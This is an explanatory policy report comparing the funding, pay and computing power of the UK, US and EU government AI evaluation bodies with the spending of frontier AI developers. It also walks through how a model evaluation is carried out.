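# Pay, budget and compute gaps between government AI institutes and frontier AI developers

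## The three institutes and what an evaluation needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office are government bodies that examine the most capable AI models. Frontier developers are the companies that train those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold.

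Developers evaluate their own models, and some also hire outside firms, which they choose and can dismiss. The three government institutes exist to provide a check that no developer commissions. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) therefore goes a little far in saying that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. But the institutes have much less money and computing power than the companies they check, and they pay lower salaries. How much that matters depends on what the evaluation work involves.

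### Origins and legal powers

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, around the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, building on the Frontier AI Taskforce it had started earlier that year. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that companies should not mark their own homework. The AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It sits inside an ordinary ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its website describes it as a startup within government. Its staff test leading models before and after release, for instance for help with cyberattacks, weak safeguards and the ability to evade human control. AISI has no legal power to make developers hand anything over, but it does have standing. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National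 Cyber Security Centre. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, lists the link with the centre among the reasons for AISI's influence.

CAISI began that same month under the name US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to develop tests and guidelines that companies would follow voluntarily. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The new mandate directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and adds assessments of foreign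 models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and by October 2026 the centre had been renamed again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as before. This report uses the more convenient name, CAISI.

CAISI's place in government is less clear than it was. It formally belongs to NIST, whose head is also CAISI's acting director. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes an informal reporting line to a White House office. Both articles rely on unnamed officials.

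CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a wider voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. It also leaves CAISI a minor role, since the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered and NIST is only consulted. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI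 models remains hidden*.

The US government can still stop a model. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer found little sign that its results affected the decision. CAISI itself has no power to compel developers, though Congress may change that. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three more ambitious proposals, each of which would create a new Commerce Department regulator, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

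The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which created it in early 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It is the only one of the three bodies that can compel a developer, a power it has had since 2 August 2026. Its officials can request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. The Office is also much broader than the other two bodies. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, one of them for AI safety and others for robotics, health and innovation policy. The Office can start an evaluation with a demand instead of a negotiation, but it still needs people who know what to ask for and how to use what they receive.

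### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a closed-weight model (one whose parameters stay on the company's servers), and an institute wants to know whether the model could help a moderately skilled attacker break into a corporate network.

The institute and the developer first agree on access, including which version of the model will be tested. If the developer supplies the model with its safeguards on and it refuses to attack anything, the testers learn something about the safeguards but almost nothing about the underlying ability. They would also want a version that does not refuse, permission to read the model's intermediate reasoning, and enough usage to run long tests. The developer will want terms in return, and the White House order mentions confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Negotiating these terms takes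 time from lawyers and senior staff, but an institute cannot simply buy the access itself.

The next step is to build the tasks. For the network question, engineers might build a mock company of a dozen machines with known weaknesses, write a scorer that records how far an intruder gets, and connect the model to the tools a human attacker would use. The tasks have to be solvable, hard enough that testers learn something from a failure, and unpublished, because the model may otherwise have seen the answers in training. AISI gives away its general testing software, Inspect, so others don't have to write their own. The rest of the work requires people who understand both network intrusion and language models, and developers want to hire the same people. It also takes longer than the 30-day window, so an institute has to start building before the model arrives.

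Then the testers run the model, many times over, because the same model on the same task will succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of *n* independent runs, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At a success rate of 30 percent, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points either way after ten runs, 9 after a hundred, and just under 3 after a thousand. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs. Rare behaviour requires even more. If a dangerous behaviour never appears in *n* runs, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/*n*, so they need about 300 clean runs to rule out a rate above one in a hundred. Testing forty tasks a hundred times each, with three ways of prompting the model, already takes 12,000 runs, and a single run can last hours for an AI agent, a model that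 carries out a long series of actions by itself. More runs do not show that the mock network resembles a real one, which depends on the people who built it.

This step requires computing power, but for a closed-weight model the developer supplies most of it. The institute sends its requests to the company's servers and either pays for the usage or receives it free. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so CAISI needed no agreement with the Chinese company Z.ai to assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. However, testers who run such a model themselves need their own chips or rented ones.

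People also need to read the records of evaluation runs. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave AP the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking can show success even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way, which only the full list of steps reveals. Software can sort the records and flag unusual ones, but deciding whether a model solved the network, stumbled on a flaw in the test, or failed because the testers gave it poor tools is skilled work. An institute short of staff will do less of it.

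A success rate means little without a human comparison, so the institute then pays professionals to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Alternatively, it recruits novices, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and measures the difference in their results, which researchers call uplift. Both designs are expensive and time-consuming. If fifty tasks take a professional eight hours on average and three people try each, that comes to 1,200 hours of expert labour before anyone compares the results. An institute may be tempted to economise here, but its report would then give the model's score without showing whether the score is alarming.

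Senior staff write up the results and have to decide how far the evidence supports a claim about real attacks. The developer usually reviews a draft for errors and trade secrets. This is reasonable, but an institute that depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model may feel some pressure to soften the wording.

Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer, ideally while there is still time to fix something, to its own government, and sometimes to the public. If the report is late, all the earlier work can lose its value. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* outlines a House bill of November 2026 that would make pre-release review by the NSA compulsory. The review would have to be finished within 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline.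 Under a rule like that, a shortage of testers could allow a model to be released before its review is finished.

### The three gaps

The budget gap is the difference between what an institute can spend and what a frontier developer spends in the same year. It is the easiest gap to make sound alarming, but it is weak evidence on its own that an institute has too little money. AP compares AI testing with the crash tests of the US road-safety agency, which does not need a carmaker's budget, only enough to pay for the car, the dummies and the wall. An institute has too little money when it cannot afford the tests that would answer its questions, and the signs of that are dropped subjects, missing human comparisons and too few runs. Unlike crash tests, though, AI test runs get longer as models manage longer tasks, and so do the human comparisons, so a budget that was adequate for one generation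 of models may not cover the next.

The pay gap is the difference in total compensation (salary, bonus, company shares and employer pension contributions) between a government post and a developer's job that calls for the same skills. A bigger budget does not automatically close it, since pay rules can stop a manager from spending the money on one engineer's salary. Posts stay empty, or people leave once they have learned the work. This would weaken the steps that depend on expertise, which are building tasks, reading runs and writing up results. A subtler worry is that some staff may expect to work next for a company they are now testing. This concerns independence more than competence, and is much harder to measure.

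The compute gap is the difference between the computing power an institute can use and the computing power a developer devotes to training and running models. It may hardly matter for ordinary tests of closed-weight models, because these run on the developer's machines, although the developer can limit the amount of testing and may see the testers' queries. The gap matters when testers want to run a large open-weight model themselves, retrain one to remove its safeguards, or repeat a developer's training experiment.

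Model access is not listed with pay, budget and compute because it depends on law or the developer's consent. Without it, even a well-funded institute could test only what any customer can.

### Rules of comparison

Published figures on the institutes mix annual funding, multi-year totals, loans and one-off sums, which can change the comparison. CAISI gets $10 million a year by appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum in a fiscal year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer adds half the loan to get about $15 million a year, and puts AISI's funding at almost six times that. AP counts only the appropriation and gets a ratio of about eight. Both methods are defensible. The comparisons below divide multi-year totals by their number of years and identify any loans and one-off sums.

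Where accounts exist, this report uses the amount spent rather than the amount announced, because the two can differ. Later governments can trim programmes that ministers have announced, and in the United States an authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate funds, which it may never do.

The headcounts of the AI Office and AISI also can't be compared directly. The European Commission's figure of more than 125 staff for the AI Office includes lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, while AISI's "100+" covers only technical staff.

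This report lists cash separately from help in kind, which means model access, usage credits, computing time or seconded staff. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports £66 million in annual funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. The computing figure is the value of national machines that AISI shares with other researchers, and AISI cannot spend it on salaries.

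This report converts pounds to dollars at a fixed rate of $1.35, a round working rate for mid-2026 that is consistent with Transformer's ratio. At that rate, £66 million is about $89 million, and a ten percent error in the rate would change that figure by about $9 million. Euro amounts stay in euros.

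## How the institutes are funded and how much they get

Each institute gets its money through a parent organisation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds AISI, NIST funds CAISI, and the European Commission funds the AI Office. Each institute's budget therefore depends on how much its parent gets and how much of that the parent passes on, but announcements usually cover only one of these decisions.

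### Britain

Every few years the British Treasury holds a spending review to set each department's spending limits for several years. Each department divides its money among its programmes. Parliament then votes on the department's totals each year, and the department later publishes accounts of what it spent. AISI is a directorate of DSIT, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so its budget is one item in DSIT's research plans. Ministers can change that item without a vote on AISI itself.

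In 2023, Rishi Sunak's government promised the first £100 million as start-up money for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Two years later, the institute had a regular annual budget. DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026, about half a percent of the department's £13.9 billion for research and development. AISI also mentions "long-term resourcing commitments" on its website.

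Those commitments are presumably the £240 million that the government announced in its June 2025 spending review, as part of £2 billion for its AI action plan. A later table from DSIT (2025) shows that the £240 million is AISI's annual budget added up over four years, at £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. A commentary in Mint lists £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million as though they were separate.

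AISI's budget falls 9 percent, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million, and is then frozen through 2029/30. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. DSIT says the money is enough "to maintain current operations", which is optimistic because AISI's tests get longer with each generation of models. The department was not short of money in general. Only two of the nine lines in its table, AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes, are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, and the EU contribution falls partly because of an automatic correction in the terms of membership. Over the same years, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, rises from £184 million to £400 million.

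In October 2026, four days before the Budget, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms the figure after the chancellor's speech. The Treasury's list of measures gives no period for AISI's £120 million, although it spreads £23 million for another body, the AI Economics Institute, "over the next three years".

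The period matters a great deal. Three full financial years remain in DSIT's plan, from 2027/28 to 2029/30. Over those three years the new money would add £40 million a year and bring AISI to £100 million. Over two years it would double the planned budget to £120 million, and over four, counting the year already under way, it would bring it to £90 million. Three years looks the most natural reading, since it matches both the end of the plan and the economics institute's money, but it is an inference. Even on the four-year reading, though, AISI would be well above its old £66 million. (The same package included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, but those are for a new biosecurity laboratory and do not belong in AISI's total.)

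*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) gives a total of £360 million without a breakdown. The article dates from spring 2026, so its total cannot include the October money. The £100 million for the taskforce plus the £240 million makes only £340 million, and adding the £66 million brings it to £406 million. The best fit may be the £66 million plus the £240 million, which makes £306 million and leaves £54 million for everything before April 2025. That would mean the taskforce and the young institute used only a little over half of the original £100 million in their first two years. This is plausible, because new organisations often spend more slowly than ministers announce, but it is a guess about what the newspaper added up.

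All of these figures are allocations or promises. DSIT warns that its four-year figures are a guide and "will not necessarily reconcile to outturn data", outturn being what a department actually spent. AISI is part of DSIT, so its spending falls within the department's accounts, which cover everything from broadband to artificial intelligence. The difference between plan and outturn could be large for a body that has trouble hiring. DSIT says that it will move money between years, reallocate it where a programme underspends, and put less into work that underperforms. If low pay kept AISI from filling its posts, the department could spend the unused salary money on something else, leaving AISI with a smaller budget.

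### The United States

Congress funds CAISI one year at a time. The president submits a request, House and Senate committees write their own bills, and both chambers must pass the same text. The resulting law sets totals for NIST's large accounts, and an accompanying explanatory statement covers smaller items such as CAISI. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress instructed agencies to follow that statement.

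According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress gave "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand this work through CAISI. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* makes clear that the second sum is part of the first. The $55 million is a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole, while the $10 million is a maximum for CAISI. NIST could have spent $60 million on AI, with only $4 million of that going to CAISI, and still followed the wording.

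CAISI ultimately received $10 million, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Senate did not pass the bill until 15 January 2026, three and a half months into the fiscal year it funded and after the longest government shutdown on record.

NIST's main research account rose by $392 million in 2026, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that $405 million of the account was for outside projects that individual members of Congress had requested. NIST's own research money fell by $13 million. CAISI's flat $10 million therefore came from a slightly smaller research budget, and CAISI has to compete with NIST's other laboratories for any increase.

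The administration wants to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to a June update on NIST's plans by two officials, Gates and Szakal. The money would pay for work on cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, Chinese frontier models and the general state of AI progress. The $11.0 million starting figure is $1 million above the ceiling that Congress set for 2026. The officials did not explain the difference, but NIST may be counting some support from its general funds. The same budget request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. If that total includes CAISI's $17 million increase, the other programmes would lose about $132 million.

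The House committee's bill provides $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the president requested. Its total for NIST is far higher than his because it restores a manufacturing programme and adds members' projects. The summary by Gates and Szakal has no separate CAISI figure for the House bill. With that laboratory budget, too, CAISI can get its $28 million only if Congress or NIST takes it from other research.

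The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. It had been unable to hold its usual meetings to amend and vote on the bills because one Republican senator was absent for a long time, the law firm Steptoe reported in September in *The Topline* (2026). The committee labels the text a draft "in preparation for markup", so it is an opening position for negotiations with the House. The general part of the *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST, in the same sentence as quantum science and weather. A figure for CAISI in either chamber's papers would indicate that chamber's intentions, but CAISI could not spend the money until both chambers had agreed on a law.

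#### Authorised and appropriated money

Congress is also considering H.R. 9363, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, which would authorise $20 million a year for the centre for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The bill would not itself give CAISI any more money, because the appropriations committees can ignore an authorisation. CAISI has so far received $10 million a year without a law of its own, so it does not strictly need an authorisation to be funded. The authorisation's value is mostly political, because it gives supporters a figure to cite when the appropriators meet.

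The bill meant to strengthen CAISI would authorise less than the $28 million the president requested for 2027. Obernolte called the bill's figure "insufficient", Roll Call reported, and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

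At a hearing the next month, Obernolte again said the right figure would be close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money and gave recruitment as a reason. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, had already said she would have voted for the amendment. In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations had asked the appropriators for an increase, though their letter named no sum (ARI, 2026). More funding therefore has support from both parties and the White House. The $100 million is still a politician's estimate, and it would be more persuasive with a list of the tests it would pay for.

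#### The continuing resolution

Congress did not finish its 2027 spending bills before the fiscal year began on 1 October, so it passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies, mostly at last year's level, until 11 December 2026. Under such a law, agencies generally cannot start or expand programmes unless Congress makes an exception, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026). The exceptions listed in The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) include food aid for mothers and small children, small-business loans, disaster relief and firefighting, but none is for NIST.

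The resolution puts CAISI's increase to $28 million on hold. It covers 72 days. Over that period, CAISI would get just under $2 million at a rate of $10 million a year, compared with about $5.5 million at the rate the administration requested. NIST has some freedom within its research account, so CAISI's share could differ a little, but the limit on expansion rules out nearly tripling it.

Funding after 11 December was still undecided on 30 November. None of the twelve annual spending bills had become law, and the House had passed only three, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Another stopgap "appears inevitable", according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and the White House has suggested that it could run to 31 March. The administration also sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants. CBS News names missile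 defence, NASA's moon programme and the rules on hemp, so CAISI's increase does not appear to be one of the prominent requests.

CAISI could lose its increase for the entire year because of a budget dispute that has nothing to do with AI. Some Democrats want to use the deadline to limit money for the war in Iran, and the two parties are hundreds of billions of dollars apart on total spending, according to Steptoe. If Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, CAISI would stay at about $10 million through September 2027, for the fourth year in a row. If Congress passed nothing, funding would lapse on 12 December, and NIST would have to send some staff home and pause routine contracts. Money left over from earlier years could keep some work going, since NIST's research funds normally remain available until spent.

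### The European Union

About every seven years, the EU's member states and the European Parliament agree on a framework that sets a spending ceiling for each broad area, and each year they adopt a budget below those ceilings. The AI Office has no separate appropriation in the annual budget. The Commission started the Office in 2024 by moving money within the Digital Europe Programme, an existing fund for digital technology. This was quick because it needed no new money from the member states, but it took money from other digital projects.

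The Commission pays its staff and its contractors from different parts of the EU budget. The salaries of permanent officials come from the administrative part, which covers the whole European civil service and limits the number of posts. The Commission can also pay contract agents, who have fixed-term or limited contracts, from a programme's support line, a small share of the programme's money set aside for running it. Money for outside work, such as building evaluations, comes from the programme's operational lines, in this case the artificial intelligence part of Digital Europe.

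All three sources also pay for many other things, so an annual total for the AI Office can only be an estimate. Even an exact total would be hard to compare with AISI's £66 million, because so much of the Office's work is not testing. The relevant figure would be the cost of its safety unit plus its evaluation contracts. Because of the split, the Office could use money left in an operational line to buy another evaluation from a contractor, but not to create a permanent post.

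The current budget framework and the Digital Europe programme both end with the 2027 budget. For 2028 to 2034, the Commission has proposed merging the programme into a much larger European Competitiveness Fund. Every member state has to accept the new framework, and Parliament has to consent. A larger fund could have more room for the AI Office, but the Office would have to compete with industrial projects that have richer and more vocal supporters. The Office has a good argument for funding because the AI Act requires the Commission to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission will have to pay for that work. The Act does not specify how many models the Office must evaluate or how thoroughly, so the Commission could formally meet its duty with a small technical budget.

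### The sums side by side

| Institute | Period | Sum | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | from 2023 | £100m for the taskforce | promised as start-up money | Sunak government |
| AISI | 2025/26 | £66m | allocated | DSIT |
| AISI | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m a year, £240m in total | planned | DSIT |
| AISI | several years, not specified | £360m | press total, before October 2026 | The New York Times |
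| AISI | not specified | £120m extra | announced October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| CAISI | fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $10m a year | received | FedScoop |
| CAISI | fiscal 2026 | up to $10m, within at least $55m for AI at NIST | enacted | Federal Budget IQ |
| CAISI | two years | $10m | loan | Transformer |
| CAISI | 1 October to 11 December 2026 | about $2m, at 2026 rates | enacted stopgap; share calculated | Mondaq |
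| CAISI | fiscal 2027 | $28.0m, up from $11.0m | requested | Gates and Szakal |
| CAISI | fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20m a year | authorisation proposed, not law | Roll Call |
| CAISI | yearly, under H.R. 9363 | $100m a year | amendment, withdrawn | Roll Call |
| AI Office | since 2024 | no separate sum | funded within wider EU budget lines | none |

No row has the status "spent". The closest are FedScoop's figures for how much money CAISI received.

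### Why the UK-US ratios differ

Journalists have put AISI's budget at about six to nine times CAISI's, depending on which figures they compare. AISI's £66 million is 8.9 times CAISI's $10 million appropriation, and Transformer's ratio is almost six only because it counts the loan. AP's ratio of about eight matches either AISI's newer budget of £60 million against the same $10 million, or £66 million against the $11.0 million in NIST's own plan.

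Six is the better figure for comparing how much work each institute could do in that year, because a dollar from the loan pays for the same testing as any other dollar. But the loan runs out after two years, and the figure for money that each institute can expect to get again is closer to nine.

The New York Times mentions AISI's £360 million, or about $480 million, in the same sentence as the $10 million that CAISI gets "this year". The first figure is 48 times the second, but this overstates the gap in annual funding because AISI's figure covers many years and CAISI's covers one.

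All these ratios leave out the other $45 million or so that NIST has to spend on AI in fiscal 2026. Some of this work, on measurement and standards, helps CAISI directly, and AISI would have to pay for similar research from its own budget. Counting the whole $55 million would reduce Britain's lead to 1.6 times, but it would overstate American spending on frontier model testing, because most of NIST's AI research is about other things. Still, the American government's total effort is larger than a comparison of the two institutes suggests. AISI's resources also include more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, which does not pay for its own testers.

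The ratio could soon change a lot in either direction. If AISI gets its extra £120 million over three years and CAISI stays at $10 million, Britain will spend 13.5 times as much. If CAISI instead gets $28 million, the ratio would be just under five. And if Congress ever appropriated Obernolte's $100 million, CAISI would get more than the £60 million ($81 million) a year originally planned for AISI.

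### How secure the money is

The three can be compared by what happens to their funding if nobody makes a decision. AISI would keep its planned £60 million until 2030, with only inflation reducing its value. A minister who wanted to save money could still choose to cut AISI without a separate vote, and DSIT has openly reserved the right to move funds around. So far the institute has survived a change of government and several changes of minister, and the largest change to its plan has been an increase.

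If the EU's member states and Parliament cannot agree on a budget by 1 January, the Commission may generally spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, so European agencies do not shut down as American ones do. The AI Office's funding is most vulnerable at the end of 2027, when the Digital Europe Programme expires. The spending ceilings in the EU's long-term budget would carry over if the next one were late, but the Commission would need another legal basis for the Office's contracts that the programme funds. The Commission could also move resources out of the Office, just as it reallocated resources to create it.

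CAISI is in the worst position. If Congress does not agree on a budget in time, the centre gets last year's funding at best and a shutdown at worst. Its allocation of "up to" $10 million is also a ceiling, which protects it less than a minimum would. CAISI has some protection against its own administration because the 2026 law forbids agencies to cut more than 5 percent of a programme's staff or funding without congressional approval, according to MeriTalk. The administration currently wants CAISI to grow, but the obstacle is the budget calendar, which the centre's supporters do not control.

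Even if Congress grants the full $28 million, the money may arrive late in the fiscal year. Suppose another stopgap funding law runs to 31 March 2027 and Congress then approves the full amount. CAISI would have spent about $5 million by then, leaving $23 million for the remaining six months. That is a yearly pace of $46 million, more than four times the earlier rate. A testing team cannot grow that fast, but NIST could carry some of the money into the next year or spend it on contracts and computing, which it can buy more quickly than it can hire people. CAISI would still have spent half a year dealing with new models on the old budget, and its managers could not have safely promised anyone a job based on the new one.

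## What developers spend and what an evaluation costs

People who compare the institutes with frontier developers use four different measures of spending, often without saying which. The narrowest is the cost of the final training run for one released model. Research computing also includes the experiments before that run and the models a company never releases. Total computing adds the cost of serving customers. Capital spending covers data centres and the chips in them, and is often paid by a company other than the developer. These sums range from hundreds of millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, so how small AISI's £66 million a year looks depends largely on which one is used.

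Evidence on what developers spend improved a lot in autumn 2026, when Anthropic published its accounts in a filing for a public share offering on 26 October and updated them a week later. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so its figures still come from leaked accounts, investor presentations and unnamed sources. Google and Meta run their AI laboratories inside much larger companies, so outsiders can only estimate what the laboratories spend.

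### The final training run

None of the four companies publishes what a final run costs. Most of the figures in circulation come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the money and computing power behind AI. Its usual method starts from the size of the run in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula:

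cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilisation (the share of peak speed reached in practice) of 30 percent, the run would have needed about 19 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would have cost about $37 million.

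For GPT-4.5, a much larger model, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). Mid-range values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 give about $375 million. Using the lowest value for all three inputs gives $130 million, and using the highest gives $1.2 billion. An estimate like this could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

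Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to chart the record cost of a training run. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The chart spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its life instead of using rental prices, so its values don't exactly match the GPT-4.5 estimate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027.

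However, the final training run is a poor measure of a company's effort, because most of the work happens before it. GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5 even as OpenAI's infrastructure kept growing, according to Epoch AI's article on the two models.

### Research computing

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only 9.6 percent of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. The $5 billion figure is uncertain. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the research figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. The underlying documents dated from September 2024 and included a forecast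 for the last quarter.

Two smaller Chinese developers disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed in Hong Kong. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year, including about $32 million (22.6 percent) on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, including about $27 million (12.3 percent) on final runs. AISI's annual budget, about $89 million, is more than twice what either company spent on final runs. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI tested in 2026, came out after the period these accounts cover and may have cost more. Developers behind the frontier can also save on experiments by copying what works. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for use in training.

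OpenAI's accounts for 2025 were leaked. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported them first and says that the Financial Times verified them. According to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, they include $19.18 billion for research and development, a category that normally covers salaries and staff shares as well as computing. Of that total, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably most of it for computing.

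A second method gives a lower estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which puts the 2025 budget at about $17 billion. It also estimates that research and serving customers each took about half of the computing in 2025, so research would have taken a little over $8 billion. Either research took more than half, or the payments to Microsoft covered other things. A range of $8 billion to $11 billion seems fair.

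Anthropic's filing allows a better estimate. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026. The site subtracted $2.38 billion for serving customers and at most $640 million for free users from Anthropic's total computing bill of $8.95 billion. The remainder includes employees' use of Claude for ordinary office work, so the company may have spent less than $5.93 billion on research alone.

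The filing can also be used to check older estimates based on press reports. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for running models, a total of $6.8 billion. The actual total was $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The estimate was only 7 percent too low, which makes the similar estimates for OpenAI more believable.

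### Total computing

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure from January to September 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). More than half of that, $9.9 billion, was spent in the third quarter. The third-quarter total is higher than the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on capacity under expensive short-term contracts, which The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports separately. Some reports make the quarter's spending look lower by omitting the total, such as Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), which mentions only "an additional $5 billion in computing costs".

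Anthropic's computing bill is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, an amount it now spends in about four days.

OpenAI's long-range spending plans are much less firm than its one-year budget, so they are not a useful benchmark for anyone's budget. In February 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that investors heard a figure of about $600 billion that month, and that a presentation five months later gave $856 billion.

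Cash burn also differs from spending on computing. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Burn is what a company pays out beyond what it takes in, so a company with large revenues can spend far more on computing than it burns.

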